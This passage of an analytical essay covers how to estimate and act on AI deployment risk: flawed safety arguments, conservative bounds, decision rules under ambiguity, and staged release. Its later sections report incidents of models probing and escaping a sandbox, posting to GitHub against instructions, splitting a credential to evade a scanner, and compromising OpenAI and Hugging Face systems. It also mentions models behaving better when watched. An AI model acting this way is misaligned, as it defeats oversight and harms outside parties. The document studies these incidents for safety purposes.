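| 1 in 10 | 1,001 |
| Certain catastrophe | 10,001 |

Reviewers can make the figure less arbitrary by asking how the argument might fail, because some flaws are much more dangerous than others. Suppose the 1% consists of a 0.9% chance of a minor slip, which would leave the risk at 1 in 100,000, and a 0.1% chance that the AI model has hidden a dangerous ability from its testers, which would make the risk 1 in 100. The average risk given a flaw is still about one in a thousand, as before. But the minor slip adds only about 0.09 in a million to the total risk, while the hidden ability adds 10 in a million. The reviewers now know which flaw to look for, and other people can dispute each part of the figure.

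This still requires a guess about each flaw. A reviewer who can't defend any guess could assume the worst, that disaster is certain if the argument is flawed. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied this assumption.

### Conservative bounds

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, consider an expert who can make only one statement about a system, such as "I am 99% confident that it fails at most once in 2,000 demands". A demand is an occasion when the system has to work, such as an emergency in a nuclear plant. Let y be the claimed failure rate and x the expert's doubt, here 1%. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly y if the expert is right and the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so

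P(failure) ≤ y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

This is the earlier formula with P(X | not A) set to 1. It removes the need to guess the risk given a flaw, but the bound is very strict because it can never be lower than P(not A), the expert's doubt. To treat a system's failure rate as 1 in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues concede that the bound is too conservative to be useful on its own.

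The worst-case bound becomes useful once the system has worked a few times. In their example, the 99% confident expert starts with a worst-case chance of failure of about 1 in 95. This falls to about 1 in 1,170 after 10 demands without a failure, and about 1 in 1,750 after 50. It falls quickly at first because even one success rules out a system that always fails. By the 3/n rule, 50 trials without a failure would alone support a bound of only 6%, so most of the reassurance comes from the expert's initial 99%, which needs good evidence of its own. The bound never drops below the original 1 in 2,000, however many demands succeed, unless the expert also thinks the system might have no faults at all.

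This could work for AI model failures that show up immediately in ordinary use, such as answering a request the model should refuse. It works much less well for catastrophes. If the claim is about the chance of a catastrophe in a year, each demand is a year of deployment, and nobody can wait 50 years for the bound to tighten. The clean record also has to meet the conditions for the 3/n rule.

Another option is to claim less for a safeguard's reliability. In the early 1990s, the emergency shutdown software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the plant's whole safety case found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a separate, simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down and justified a stronger claim. Later tests supported the lower standard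 with high confidence. An AI company that doubts its model will always refuse dangerous requests could similarly claim less for the refusals and rely more on a simple limit on who can use the model.

### Does the method inflate every risk?

Allowing for an unknown flaw in the analysis tends to raise a very low risk estimate. Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw can also mean the true risk is lower than claimed, but if the claimed risk is one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and only very slightly lower. For the same reason, an argument that disaster is 99.9% certain could also be flawed, and allowing for that lowers the estimate.

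The method does not raise every tiny probability by much. A lottery company may have miscounted its tickets, but even then a particular ticket would almost certainly lose. P(X | not A), the chance that the ticket wins if the calculation is wrong, is small because people have reasons to expect a loss that don't depend on the exact count. The correction to a safety case should also be small if there are good reasons, separate from its main argument, to expect no harm. Reviewers also have to avoid counting the same doubt twice. If the analysts have already raised their estimate to allow for a flawed risk model, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it raised a risk rating to account for general uncertainty, adding the full correction on top would overstate the risk.

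The most worrying objection is that someone could use the method to block anything. No argument is certain, so an opponent can always say that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible way for the pencil to do it, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two worries cancel out. This reply works for the pencil, but it may not work for releasing a highly capable AI model, because people have described plausible ways for such a model to cause a disaster. The case for holding the model back could also be flawed, for instance if the delay leaves hospitals without a defence against cyberattacks, so a fair reviewer has to apply the same correction to both options.

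Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a big enough imagined disaster justifies almost any demand, however unlikely it is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that this has little bearing on AI because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answer works only for critics who accept those probabilities. For everyone else, it seems reasonable to ask an objector to name a specific flaw and explain how it would lead to harm, as reviewers do when they raise a defeater.

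Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. In one example, their correction raises a claimed risk from one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that their whole approach is wrong and the original figure should stand, the weighted average of the two figures is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original claim.

### Why arguments about AI may fail together

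The collider physicists could rely on stars that had been bombarded for a billion years. AI companies have a few years of experience with systems that change every few months, and hardly any record of how often arguments for deploying them turn out to be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine took over a century to develop the shared terms and reporting systems that let people count the harms from drugs. Until AI has something similar, a reviewer who says that a safety case has a 1% chance of being flawed is making a judgement, and it may be more honest to give a range.

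The usual remedy is to add a second argument, but how much it helps depends on what the two have in common. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled two arguments for a software system's safety, a long run of tests without a failure and a mathematical proof that the program met its specification (the document describing what it should do). In one fairly plausible case, adding the proof cut the doubt by two thirds. But an error in the specification could undermine both arguments, because the people marking the tests might share the same mistaken idea.

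They also found cases where a completely successful second argument lowered confidence overall, though they don't claim that this happens with real experts. Something similar could happen with AI. If a model gets a perfect score on two difficult safety tests, a reviewer may wonder whether it recognised both as tests.

Even a small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of extra arguments. Suppose a company argues that its AI model lacks a dangerous skill, that its safeguards would block anyone trying to use the skill, and that monitoring would catch whoever got through. Each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three arguments are flawed is one in a million. But if a tenth of each 1% comes from one shared assumption, that the AI model behaves in use as it did in tests, the chance that all three are flawed is about one in a thousand.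 In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby have since developed a way of calculating confidence that treats claims differently depending on how independent they are, but someone still has to notice the shared assumption.

AI companies could copy the collider physicists by assuming that each argument is false before making the next, because an argument that works only when an earlier one is true isn't a separate layer. They would test the safeguards as if the AI model had the dangerous skill, perhaps using another model known to have it, and test the monitoring with the safeguards switched off.

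Besides hostile review, Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether the risk model also accurately predicts smaller accidents, which happen often enough to count. If the model predicts about 10 minor incidents a year and the company sees 60, the company shouldn't trust its estimates for catastrophes.

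## Choosing when the evidence supports no single probability

After allowing for possible flaws in a company's risk analysis, reviewers may be able to say only that the chance of serious harm is between 0.1% and 5%. The company still has to decide what to do, and economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing. With the same figures, one rule leads to immediate release, another to gradual release, and a third to no release.

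### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make and that no single probability can explain. In one example, there are two urns of 100 balls each. The first has 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the second has red and black balls in unknown proportion. Players choose an urn to draw from and win $100 if they draw the winning colour. Most of the people he asked chose the first urn when red was the winning colour, and again when black was.

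Choosing the first urn both when betting on red and when betting on black suggests that the player puts the chance of each color in the second urn below 50%, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. Some players stood by their choices after thinking them over, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice they were violating.

Ellsberg called such situations ambiguous and thought that many people in them act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call this behaviour ubiquitous in the real world, but its prevalence doesn't show that it is wise.

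One way to make sense of the players is to represent their beliefs as a set of probabilities, containing every assignment the evidence leaves open. For the first urn, the set contains only a 50% chance of red, while for the second it contains every chance from 0 to 100%. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one probability, where the person believes only what every member accepts. A company has the same kind of set if its reviewers can only narrow the chance of harm to between 0.1% and 5%.

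### One decision to try the rules on

Suppose a company can deploy a new AI model to everyone now, release it in stages starting with a small group, or hold it back. The payoffs below are in invented units that combine gains to the company and its users with harm to everyone else.

| Option | If the AI model is safe | If it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | +10 | −500 |
| Staged release | +7 | −60 |
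| Hold | 0 | 0 |

A harmful AI model costs less under staged release because the company expects to notice the harm and stop before most customers have access. If p is the chance that the AI model is harmful, the expected values are

Deploy now: 10(1 − p) − 500p = 10 − 510p

Staged release: 7(1 − p) − 60p = 7 − 67p

Hold: 0

Expected utility, the standard rule in economics, requires a single best estimate of p. The company calculates each option's expected value at that estimate and picks the option with the highest. With a best estimate of 0.5%, deploying is worth 7.45 and staging 6.67, so the company deploys.

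That lead is fragile, because deploying beats staging only if p is below 3/443, or about 0.68%, which is just above the best estimate. The top of the company's range for p is fifty times the bottom. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 440 comparable deployments without harm to bring the 95% upper bound on p down to 0.68%.

### Rules that ignore probability

In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for people who know nothing about how likely each outcome is. Under maximin, they look at the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

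choose the option with the highest min(payoff if safe, payoff if harmful)

Under maximin, the company holds, because the worst outcomes are −500 for deploying, −60 for staging and 0 for holding. It would hold even if the chance of harm were one in a trillion, so maximin is a poor rule for anyone who has evidence about p. Holding wins only because its value is zero in both columns of the table. If holding the AI model back could leave hospitals open to attacks, with an outcome of −70, staging would have the best worst outcome.

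Savage suggested a different rule in 1951. Regret is the gap between what an option pays and what the best option would have paid in the same circumstances:

regret = best available payoff − payoff received

Under minimax regret, the company picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the AI model turns out to be harmful, the regret is 500 for deploying it and 60 for staging it. The regret for holding back is at most 10, the gain the company misses if the AI model is safe. So the company holds back under this rule too, again without using anything it knows about p.

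### Rules that use the whole range

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler combined Wald's caution with sets of probabilities. Under maxmin expected utility, the company works out an option's expected value at every probability in the set S, keeps the lowest value, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest:

choose the option with the highest min over p in S of E(option, p)

where E(option, p) is the option's expected value when the chance of harm is p. Both releases do worst at 5%, where deploying is worth −15.5 and staging 3.65, so the company stages.

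Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions must choose as if following the maxmin rule. The most distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, is about hedging. If a player likes a bet on red from Ellsberg's second urn exactly as much as a bet on black, tossing a coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The condition requires the player to like the coin toss at least as much as either bet. The maxmin rule allows the player to strictly prefer the toss, which someone with a single probability would have no reason to do.

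Regret also works better when calculated from expected values than from outcomes alone. At a 0.1% chance of harm, deploying is best, and the expected value of staging is 2.56 lower. At 5%, staging is best, and the expected value of deploying is 19.15 lower. Staging has the smallest maximum regret, so the company chooses it.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that people could weigh the best case against the worst. With sets of probabilities, his index is

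α × (highest expected value) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected value)

where α runs from 0 for a complete pessimist to 1 for a complete optimist. A company that weighs the two equally stages. It deploys only if α is above about 0.88. Ellsberg's own rule, as Bradley (2024) notes in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, combines the value at the best estimate with the lowest value. The company would then deploy only if it gave the best estimate more than 96% of the weight.

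| Rule | Deploy now | Staged release | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at 0.5% | 7.45 | 6.67 | 0 | Deploy |
| Maximin over outcomes | −500 | −60 | 0 | Hold |
| Minimax regret over outcomes (lowest wins) | 500 | 60 | 10 | Hold |
| Maxmin expected utility | −15.5 | 3.65 | 0 | Stage |
| Minimax regret over expected values (lowest wins) | 19.15 | 2.56 | 9.49 | Stage |
| Best and worst case, equal weights | −3.0 | 5.3 | 0 | Stage |

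Some theorists prefer the unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if it does better at every probability in the set. Staging beats holding because its expected value is positive at every probability up to 5%. But deploying is better than staging at 0.1% and worse at 5%, so the rule doesn't rank them. This partial ranking seems a fair description of what the evidence establishes. A company could use it to rule out holding, but would need some further reason, such as caution, to choose between deploying and staging.

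### Demanding more confidence when more is at stake

With a fixed set of probabilities, maxmin can be very cautious. If the gain from immediate deployment were +30 instead of +10, its expected value would be about 27 at the best estimate, four times that of staging. But its worst case would be 3.5, just below staging's 3.65, so the company would still choose staging. Maxmin is also as cautious about trivial decisions as about enormous ones. Hill points out that someone who uses the widest possible range of probabilities for a billion-dollar bet on an urn has to use the same range for a one-dollar bet.

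Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that the more is at stake, the more confidence a person should require in a belief before relying on it. His example is a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Based on experts' estimates, the governor puts the chance of the fumes reaching the fields at no more than 1 in 100,000 and approves the factory. The factory plan falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the site instead. The same winds would carry its pollen, so the chance of it reaching the fields is the same, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times larger. According to expected utility theory, the governor should approve this too. But the governor hesitates, because they are confident enough in the estimate to approve the factory but not the modified maize.

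Hill gives a simplified numerical example. The governor is certain that the chance of the bad outcome is at most 1%, and advisers think it is at most 1 in 100,000. A small gamble pays $10,000 or loses $1 million. The governor uses the advisers' figure, which makes the gamble worth at least about $9,990, and accepts it. A large gamble pays $10 million or loses $1 billion. For this one, the governor relies only on the 1% limit. The gamble is then worth −$100,000 in the worst case, so the governor turns it down.

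The rule has two ingredients. One is a series of nested sets of probabilities, from a narrow set that experts hold with little confidence to a wide one that they hold with a great deal. The other is a function that assigns a set to each level of stakes. The company then chooses

the option with the highest min over p in S(stakes) of E(option, p)

where S(stakes) gets wider as the stakes rise.

Suppose experts give 0.5% as their best estimate, 0.2% to 1% with moderate confidence, and 0.1% to 5% with high confidence. The company decides beforehand to use the best estimate for possible losses up to 10, the middle range for losses up to 100, and the widest range above that. Deploying could lose 500, so the company uses the widest range and values deploying at −15.5. Staging could lose only 60, so the company uses the middle range, values staging at 6.33, and chooses to stage. If every payoff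 were a hundredth of the size, the company would use the best estimate for both options and deploy. Under ordinary maxmin, it would stage at either scale.

A company could exploit this by splitting a large deployment into a hundred small ones. Each would be small enough to approve on the best estimate, but together they would make up the deployment the company had just turned down. If they all share a flaw, they fail together. The obvious defence is to measure the stakes of the whole programme, but Hill's rule doesn't require this, because he leaves open how to measure stakes and uses the worst possible outcome mainly to keep the analysis concrete.

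### Stress-testing a plan

All these rules require someone to fill in the table first, and its payoffs may be as doubtful as its probabilities. In robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts start with a candidate plan and test it against many possible futures, each with different assumptions. They then look for what the futures where the plan does badly have in common, revise the plan to address it, and run the tests again.

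Staged release is a natural candidate here. Its loss of 60 depends on the company noticing the harm quickly, so the analysts vary the size of that loss as well as the chance of harm. The table gives the expected value of staging in each of twenty futures, which are enough to show a pattern.

| Chance of harm | Loss 60 | Loss 150 | Loss 300 | Loss 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
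| 0.5% | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 6.3 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 5.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 | −3.1 |
| 5% | 3.7 | −0.9 | −8.4 | −18.4 |

Staging does worse than holding in four futures, all with a fairly high chance of harm and a slow response. The company could repair the plan by starting with a smaller group, so that it loses no more than 100 even if it responds slowly. If the smaller start cut the gain from +7 to +6, staging would still be worth 0.7 at a 5% chance of harm. The analysts would then look for futures in which the new plan does badly, such as one where the harm appears only after the company has opened access to everyone.

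Staging succeeds in 16 of the 20 futures, but that 80% depends on which futures the analysts chose to include. Adding more rows with chances below 1% would raise the percentage without making the plan any safer. The four futures in which the plan fails are more useful to report, because people who disagree about how likely they are can still agree to prepare for them.

There is little sign so far that AI companies make deployment decisions this way. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends the method and thinks the field has neglected it. Mengesha finds that companies have clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards, but none for trouble that crosses risk categories, such as a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators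 and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in specified scenarios. The registry would test how well their plans fit together in a crisis, but it would not settle whether a company should release a particular AI model.

### Adding futures that nobody has imagined

Analysts using robust decision making can examine thousands of futures and still miss a harm that appears in none of them. Carpenter and colleagues want their teams of scenario writers and insurance underwriters to find such harms. They worry about what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of expecting only the kinds of disaster that have already happened.

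The writers describe what caused each catastrophe and what might have stopped it. Decision-makers later combine the underwriters' estimates for many scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues see value in keeping the writers and underwriters independent, so that people who have just invented a frightening story don't also judge how likely it is.

They start from a standard insurance formula for the total loss over a period t:

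X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters, which varies by chance, and each Z is the cost of one. If underwriters expect an AI-assisted attack on hospitals once every 20 years, at an average cost of $3 billion, the expected loss is $150 million a year. Underwriters need some idea of what an attack would involve to estimate the Zs, and the written scenario is meant to provide it.

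A new scenario could move the top of the company's range. Suppose the writers describe a plausible disaster that nobody had considered, and the underwriters raise the highest chance of harm from 5% to 12%. Staging would then be worth −1.0 in the worst case, so the company would hold under maxmin. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to calm exaggerated fears, since a disaster that sounds likely in outline may look much less likely once somebody writes down every step. If careful work brought the top of the range below 0.68%, the company would deploy under maxmin.

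The underwriting is probably the weaker half. Hurricane insurers have about 120 years of usable records, and their models still disagree. Insurers covering AI disasters would have almost no records, so their premiums might reflect little more than the scenario writers' guesses.

### Why not settle on one number?

Bayesians, who hold that a rational person has a single probability for every event, would say that the company doesn't need a range. It can average the values in the range, weighting each by how likely it thinks that value is to be correct. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 5%, the average is 0.95%. Whatever the company says about its ignorance, it will end up acting on some odds, as Knight conceded about single decisions.

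This objection is stronger than it may look, partly because a Bayesian doesn't have to be reckless. An average of 0.95% is above the switching point of 0.68%, so this company would stage. It would stage whenever it put more than about 4% of the weight on the 5% figure and the rest on 0.5%. The table's case for deploying used 0.5% as the average, when it may have been only the most plausible single figure. Much of the apparent conflict between expected utility and maxmin disappears once the company averages properly.

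The remaining dispute is about where the weights come from. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* describes how a leading firm that models hurricanes for insurers takes a weighted average of 13 models, some of which contradict each other. Modelers usually set such weights by scoring each model against past storms, but there are few major hurricanes to score it on. There are also dozens of scoring methods, and almost any reasonable answer could rank first under one of them. Some insurers distrust the average enough to multiply it by an extra factor, which managers choose without any principled method. Weights on different estimates of harm from AI would have even less support.

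*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, defends using a single probability even in harder cases than this. In his example, as retold in an online summary of the paper, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. This evidence doesn't clearly favor 40% over 30% as the chance that the next object is toothpaste. Many philosophers would answer with a range, perhaps 10% to 80%, but Elga thinks a rational person still needs one number.

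Hill replies with a medical example. A doctor thinks that each of two patients has a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. The first patient's tests all agree, while the second patient's tests contradict each other. A doctor who maximises expected utility has to recommend the same treatment for both, and Hill asks whether it would be unreasonable to be more cautious with the second. A Bayesian can answer that the doctor should order more tests for the second patient, because new results are more likely to change that patient's estimate. This is a good answer when there is time for more tests, but it helps less when the doctor, or the company, has to choose today.

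A formal argument, the Dutch book argument, also supports single probabilities. Suppose the ball must be red or black, and someone will buy or sell a bet on each color for 40 cents, with each bet paying $1 if it wins. An opponent can buy both bets for 80 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. Only people whose prices follow the laws of probability are safe from sure losses of this kind.

Hill points out that the argument assumes people will buy and sell at the same price. Someone who knows that an urn of 100 balls has at least 10 black and 20 white ones might pay up to $100,000 for a $1 million bet on black, and demand at least $800,000 to sell one. Between those prices, this person doesn't trade, and nobody can force a sure loss, which answers the charge of incoherence. But a company deciding about a release can't decline to choose in the same way, because holding back is also a choice with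 its own consequences.

### Plans that come apart over time

People who use sets of probabilities can also make choices that look foolish when taken together. Suppose a maxmin player knows that between 25% and 75% of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black. One bet wins $30 on red and loses $20 on black. Its worst expected value is −$7.50, so the player declines. A second bet on the same draw wins $30 on black and loses $20 on red, and the player declines it for the same reason. Accepting both would have guaranteed $10.

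A player who knows that both bets are coming can avoid this by judging them as a package. A harder case uses another of Ellsberg's urns, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The player wins $100 if the ball is yellow, and must also choose either red or black as a second winning colour. Before the draw, choosing black guarantees 60 winning balls out of 90, while choosing red guarantees only 30, so the maxmin player plans to choose black. After the draw, the player is told that the ball isn't yellow. The chance of red is now at least a third, but there may be no black balls, so the player now prefers red.

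The player has abandoned the plan in the only case where it mattered, and could have predicted doing so. A company might do the same if it planned to expand a release after a clean trial, then got a clean result and found that expanding was now the wrong choice under its decision rule. Someone who has a single probability and updates it in the standard way never has this problem.

One remedy is to commit to the original plan before the trial starts. Another is to predict the change of mind and choose only among plans that the company will actually carry out. The first can bind a company to a plan it no longer likes, and the second may rule out the best plan. Hill accepts that this is debatable, but thinks the trouble single probabilities have with severe uncertainty outweighs any advantage they have in decisions made over time. Hill is probably right about one release with very thin evidence,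 but consistency matters more for a company that makes dozens of linked decisions a year.

### Who draws the range

Under maxmin, the company's decision depends entirely on the top of the range, because both kinds of release get worse as the chance of harm rises. It deploys if the top is below about 0.68%, stages if it is between that and 10.4%, and holds if it is higher. Minimax regret over expected values also takes account of the bottom of the range, and it is more willing to release. Here is what four imaginary groups would conclude from the same payoffs:

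| Who draws the range | Chance of harm | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax regret over expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product team | 0.1% to 0.5% | Deploy | Deploy |
| The company's safety team | 0.1% to 1% | Stage | Deploy |
| Outside evaluators | 0.1% to 5% | Stage | Stage |
| A critic of the company | 0.1% to 15% | Hold | Stage |

Switching rules changes the answer in two rows, but it can also change under either rule if we use a different set of probabilities. Bradley complains that theorists have paid surprisingly little attention to the size of the set. Most don't take a position on whether its size should reflect the evidence or the decision-maker's attitude to uncertainty.

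Someone has to judge which probabilities belong in the set, because the evidence alone may rule out almost none of them. Hill gives the example of an urn from which a million draws have been made, half of them black. An observer can strictly rule out only that the urn is all black or all white, since any other proportion could have produced those draws, however improbably. Somebody therefore has to discard the far-fetched possibilities, and people can disagree about how far-fetched is too far. With hurricanes, a set that is too wide would stop insurers from offering much of the cover they now sell, while one that is too narrow would leave out uncertainty that matters to them.

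Maxmin also makes it hard to tell why a range is narrow. A company that uses a range of 0.1% to 0.5% may know more than its critics, or may be less worried about being wrong. Hill's version separates the two by having experts supply the nested ranges and their confidence in each, while policymakers decide how much confidence a given level of stakes requires. Two people can then agree about the evidence and still disagree openly about how cautious to be.

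Climate science has something close to the first half of this. Hill's *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (2025) quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C. It has high confidence that the figure is likely between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, examines how such graded findings could be used in a formal decision rule.

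Frontier AI has no comparable body of graded estimates, and Ziosi and colleagues report that it lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast. A company could still use the same division of labour, asking outside experts for ranges at two or three levels of confidence and having its board decide in advance which level applies to a loss of a given size. The company should collect the ranges before it shows the experts the payoffs, because experts who already know that the decision changes at 0.68% will find it hard to ignore that when they choose between 0.6% and 0.7%.

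## Staged release and the power to stop

In the payoff table, a company whose AI model is safe gains 7 from a staged release and 10 from deploying to everyone at once. By staging the release, the company gives up 3 for a chance to find a problem and stop before most customers have access. This is worthwhile only if the early stage is likely to reveal the problem, does limited harm, and leaves someone still able and willing to stop; otherwise, a staged release can be as much of a gamble as a full one.

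### The value of keeping an option open

Economists worked out the logic of this exchange for land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered wilderness that could never be restored once developed. Flooding a valley for a dam is permanent, while leaving it wild this year still allows someone to build the dam next year. If people may learn more about what the valley is worth, waiting has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits misses. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD calls this extra value quasi-option value and explains that it arises when a decision is uncertain and irreversible and there is a chance to learn more before making it.

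The company's own figures show how it works. Suppose the chance of harm is 5% and the company has to commit itself today. Deploying to everyone is worth −15.5, so it holds the AI model back and gets 0. Now suppose that going slowly would reveal for certain whether the model is harmful, before it did any damage. The company would release a safe model for a gain of 7 and cancel a harmful one, which gives an expected value of

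0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 0 = 6.65

The chance to learn is therefore worth 6.65, even after subtracting the loss from the delay. These are ordinary expected values, so the result doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. If the chance of harm were 0.5%, going slowly would be worth 6.97, less than the 7.45 the company expects from deploying at once, because the delay would lose more value than the information added.

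Delay has this value only if somebody learns from it. It can also do permanent harm, for instance by holding up a medical treatment. The OECD points out that investments, such as those in fishing fleets, can be irreversible too. If a company builds data centres for a full launch before its trial has finished, it can't recover the money, and its managers may find it harder to cancel the launch.

### Where the loss of 60 comes from

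Real trials do some damage and sometimes miss the problem. The loss of 60 in the payoff table assumes that a harmful AI model does 10 units of damage during the trial and that the company has a 90% chance of catching the problem and stopping. Otherwise it expands the release and loses another 500:

loss = 10 + 0.1 × 500 = 60

If d is the chance of catching the problem and p is the chance that the AI model is harmful, the value of staging is

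7(1 − p) − p × [10 + 500(1 − d)]

The result is very sensitive to d. With a 5% chance of harm:

| Chance of catching the problem | Loss if the AI model is harmful | Value of staging |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6.15 |
| 90% | 60 | 3.65 |
| 75% | 135 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 260 | −6.35 |
| 0% | 510 | −18.85 |

Holding is worth 0, so staging is worthwhile only if the company has at least about a 75% chance of catching the problem. If it has no chance, staging is worse than deploying to everyone, because the company takes on the burden of a trial and learns nothing from it. The break-even point rises with the danger. If the chance of harm were 10%, the company would need about an 89% chance of catching the problem.

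A 75% chance is harder to reach than it may seem, because the problem has to appear during the trial, somebody has to recognise it, and the company has to stop before it expands access. If each of these has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which makes staging slightly worse than holding.

The damage done during the trial also matters. If it were 200 instead of 10, staging would be worth −5.85 even with a 90% chance of catching the problem.

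The company could catch more problems by stopping on weaker evidence, but it would also have more false alarms. Suppose a stricter rule raises the chance of catching a harmful AI model from 50% to 90% but also cancels one safe model in five. The value of staging then rises from −6.35 under the laxer rule to about 2.3, because with these payoffs a missed problem does much more harm than a false alarm.

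### What developers learn from limited use

Developers argue that limited use reveals behaviour that no set of tests would find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports this with the company's experience with a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one exercise, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and had instructions to post the results only on Slack, which the company uses for messaging. The benchmark's public rules, however, required participants to submit results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. On another task, the model split a login credential in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

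OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such failures. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

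This is good evidence that limited use can expose what tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the repairs were sufficient, because OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong in the recreated situations. Stopping also did not undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Fortunately, the submission revealed only a better training technique, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to recall a password or the design of a toxin.

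Lawmakers also have to choose between acting early and waiting to learn. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, warns that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious risks. It presents California's frontier AI law as a way to collect evidence in the meantime, since the law makes companies disclose how they manage risk and lets public bodies check what they say. If one company found a flaw during a trial release, that kind of disclosure could alert a second company to the same flaw.

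### What a small trial misses

Suppose an AI model fails seriously once in 100,000 uses. By the 3/n rule, a trial needs about 300,000 uses to have a 95% chance of showing the failure, and the company should expect three failures during the trial. That is acceptable for finding the flaw before a billion uses if each failure means that a customer loses some files, but not if a failure could kill thousands of people, because the trial itself would then be a disaster.

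Staged release works best for harms that are fairly common and individually small. For rare catastrophes, a company has to watch for near misses, such as blocked attempts to escape a sandbox, and hope that they have the same causes as the catastrophe.

Some harms also take longer to appear than a trial is likely to last. A biological attack can take years to prepare, so a six-week trial would record no attack whether or not the AI model had helped the attacker. The company can look for earlier signs, such as a user asking about one suspicious step after another. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for misuse after it happens, which lets them combine evidence from several accounts.

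Other harms stay hidden because someone conceals them. A criminal who discovers a dangerous use during the trial has a strong reason to keep quiet until the company expands access. An AI model that behaves better when its inputs look like a test might also behave better in a closely watched trial.

Limiting the early stage to trustworthy users makes it safer but less informative. OpenAI offers some of its strongest cybersecurity and life-science abilities only to people it has vetted. If vetted security experts used an AI model for a year without misusing it, OpenAI would still learn little about what criminals would do with the same model. Because ordinary customers aren't vetted, a trial with them would reveal more but could also do more damage.

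### Use inside the company is already deployment

Companies often treat their own staff as the first and safest group of users, but an AI model used internally may have far more access than a customer would give it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the internal stage, according to 日本時事新聞, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its computing infrastructure. The small number of users is therefore a poor guide to the possible damage. A model that quietly altered the source code could affect products used by millions of people who never had access to the model.

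AI models can harm outsiders even at the research stage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models in the cybersecurity test before OpenAI's August pause got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to test the models' full abilities, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 reports that the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a company that assessed risk only before public releases would not have assessed that model.

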